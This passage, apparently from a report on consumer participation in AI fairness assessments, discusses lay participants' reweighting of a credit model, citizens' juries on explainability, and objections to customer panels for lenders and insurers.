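| Ratio for gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ratio for marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
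| Ratio for age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Pooling the new weights as well made all three ratios worse, and the gender ratio fell below 0.8. This may be partly because many people judged the same applications and their answers could conflict. Participants may also have had a goal other than equal approval rates. When asked what fairness meant, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them. In the first study, participants most often changed the weight of car ownership, which they thought should count for much less. They wanted income to count for far more.

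Later experiments asked people about their goals more directly. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) studied 26 people in *I think this is fair*. Participants wanted to check for unfairness well beyond the characteristics the law protects, and they set stricter limits on differences than experts usually do. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people turn their ideas of fairness into tests a computer could run. One participant wanted to know how often the model correctly identified good borrowers among foreign workers who had once been late with payments. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), another 18 people chose fairness measures individually, then negotiated a shared choice in teams.

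These experiments suggest that lay people are better placed to say what a lender should check than to set the weights in its model. A consumer panel could ask the bank to compare refusal rates for people returning from parental leave, and the bank's analysts could then look for the cause of any gap. No bank used the participants' changes on real customers, so it is unknown whether borrowers would have been better off.

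### The citizens' juries of 2019

A citizens' jury gives a small group of ordinary people several days to hear from experts, question them and reach a view. In 2019 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, held two such juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester. The jurors had to weigh accuracy against explanation, for example by choosing between a very accurate system that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did.

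Most jurors put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations for recruitment and criminal justice. The ICO and the institute drew on these answers in their 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, where they told organisations to fit the explanation to the context.

None of the cases involved finance, but a refused loan seems more like a job rejection than a stroke, because the applicant can correct a mistake or change something before applying again. The organisers also chose the trade-off that jurors considered, and the jurors might have asked for something else if they had been free to set the question.

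### Objections, and how far they hold

Customers' representatives can learn a lot from a system's results without the access to its workings that firms argue would give away trade secrets. Citizens Advice did this using only price quotes. Where confidential data are essential, a regulator can examine them and publish only the findings, but representatives then have to trust the regulator's analysis.

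Firms have a stronger reason for secrecy in fraud control. If an insurer reveals that it investigates thefts in the first 14 days of a policy, fraudsters will wait until day 15. They would gain much less from learning that investigators clear 90% of flagged claims in one city and 60% in another, but a consumer body could use those figures to ask why so many honest people in the first city come under suspicion. Firms can publish such error rates and keep the warning signs secret.

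Representatives' lack of expertise is a difficulty. After Taka and colleagues' second study, 21 participants described the screen as complex or confusing, and 17 complained of too much information or too little time. Giving representatives more time and an independent analyst would help. They can also notice some problems without understanding the model, such as a form that has no space for parental leave.

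Panels are rarely representative of all customers. Citizens Advice started with people in debt, and 345 of Nakao and colleagues' 388 participants were from Europe. This matters if a firm treats a panel's opinion as a vote, but much less if the panel's job is to find problems, because one person can point out a fault that affects thousands. A survey is better for finding out how common a view is. For the Mills Review, the FCA surveyed 5,026 people with a bank account. Even the regulator's data on six million policies underrepresented areas with more minority residents.

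A firm can consult customers' representatives, ignore them and still claim their support, which is the hardest objection to answer. Representatives can't prevent this practice, but a duty to reply publicly would expose it. The FCA must respond publicly to a super-complaint within 90 days. A bank could adopt the same rule for its customer panel, publishing each recommendation with its reasons for accepting or refusing it. The panel should also be free to publish its own account, and to resign if the bank always refuses its recommendations.
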